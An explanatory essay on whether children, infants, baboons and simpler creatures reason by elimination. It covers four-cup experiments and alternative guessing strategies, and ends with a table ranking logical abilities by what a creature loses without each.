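Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey made the test harder in 2016 by using four cups. They hid one sticker in each of two pairs, then showed children that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has a 50% chance. Children aged three to five passed, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon gave a similar task to a small group of olive baboons in 2021, and the baboons favoured the certain cup. Avoiding the empty cup would not by itself explain this preference.

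A creature that avoided the empty cup and picked at random from the rest would choose the certain cup 33% of the time. A creature with no idea of "or" could do better by guessing one location in each pair, treating both guesses as facts, and moving a guess if it saw that cup was empty. It would then choose between two places where it thought there was food, and would pick the certain cup 50% of the time. Brian Leahy and Carey argued in 2020 that young children may do something like this. To show that it reasons by elimination, a creature therefore has to do clearly better than 50%.

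Infants may show an early form of it. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed 12- and 19-month-olds two objects whose top halves looked the same. The objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one of them up, leaving only its top visible. When the other object then appeared, the infants could work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong one, and their pupils widened when the inference became possible. But infants might behave in much the same way if they had guessed what was in the cup and changed their guess when they saw that object elsewhere.

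A creature could also use probabilities. If it gives each of two cups a 50% chance of holding a hidden piece of food and then sees that one is empty, its expectation for the other should rise to 100%. This is still elimination in a sense, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, but the creature doesn't need a separate rule for "or".

### What a mind could do without

The table ranks these abilities from the hardest to do without to the easiest. Minds in different surroundings might reverse some neighbouring rows.

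| Ability | What a creature loses without it |
|---|---|
| Settling on one of two incompatible acts | It can't act at all |
| Responding to one thing as a sign of another | It can't use evidence or learn |
| Keeping track of which properties belong to which lasting object | It confuses a lame fox with a healthy one |
| Eliminating alternatives | It searches longer, or walks into the wrong grove |
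| Putting things in order | It has to compare all 45 pairs of ten rivals, when nine comparisons of neighbours could be enough |
| Having degrees of belief that add up | It loses when costs fall within certain limits |
| Having preferences that never form a circle | It loses to a persistent trader |
| Applying general rules to any subject | It can't do mathematics, and may plan less well |

Even bacteria have something like the first two. An *E. coli* cell compares the amount of food around it now with the amount a few seconds ago, then either keeps swimming or tumbles in a new direction. It doesn't need to track objects, and an animal that filters food from open water might hardly need to. Putnam's minimal principle, that not every statement is both true and false, would go above the first row for any creature that makes statements. That excludes bacteria, although their motors still have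 to turn one way or the other.

At the other end, nearly every animal that ever lived managed without general rules of logic. How much the middle rows matter depends on where the creature lives. Elimination helps most when there are few places to look, and an order helps most when each animal has many rivals it can't safely fight. Baboons and paper wasps live in ranked groups. A solitary deep-sea hunter that rarely meets the same animal twice would gain much less from remembering who beat whom.
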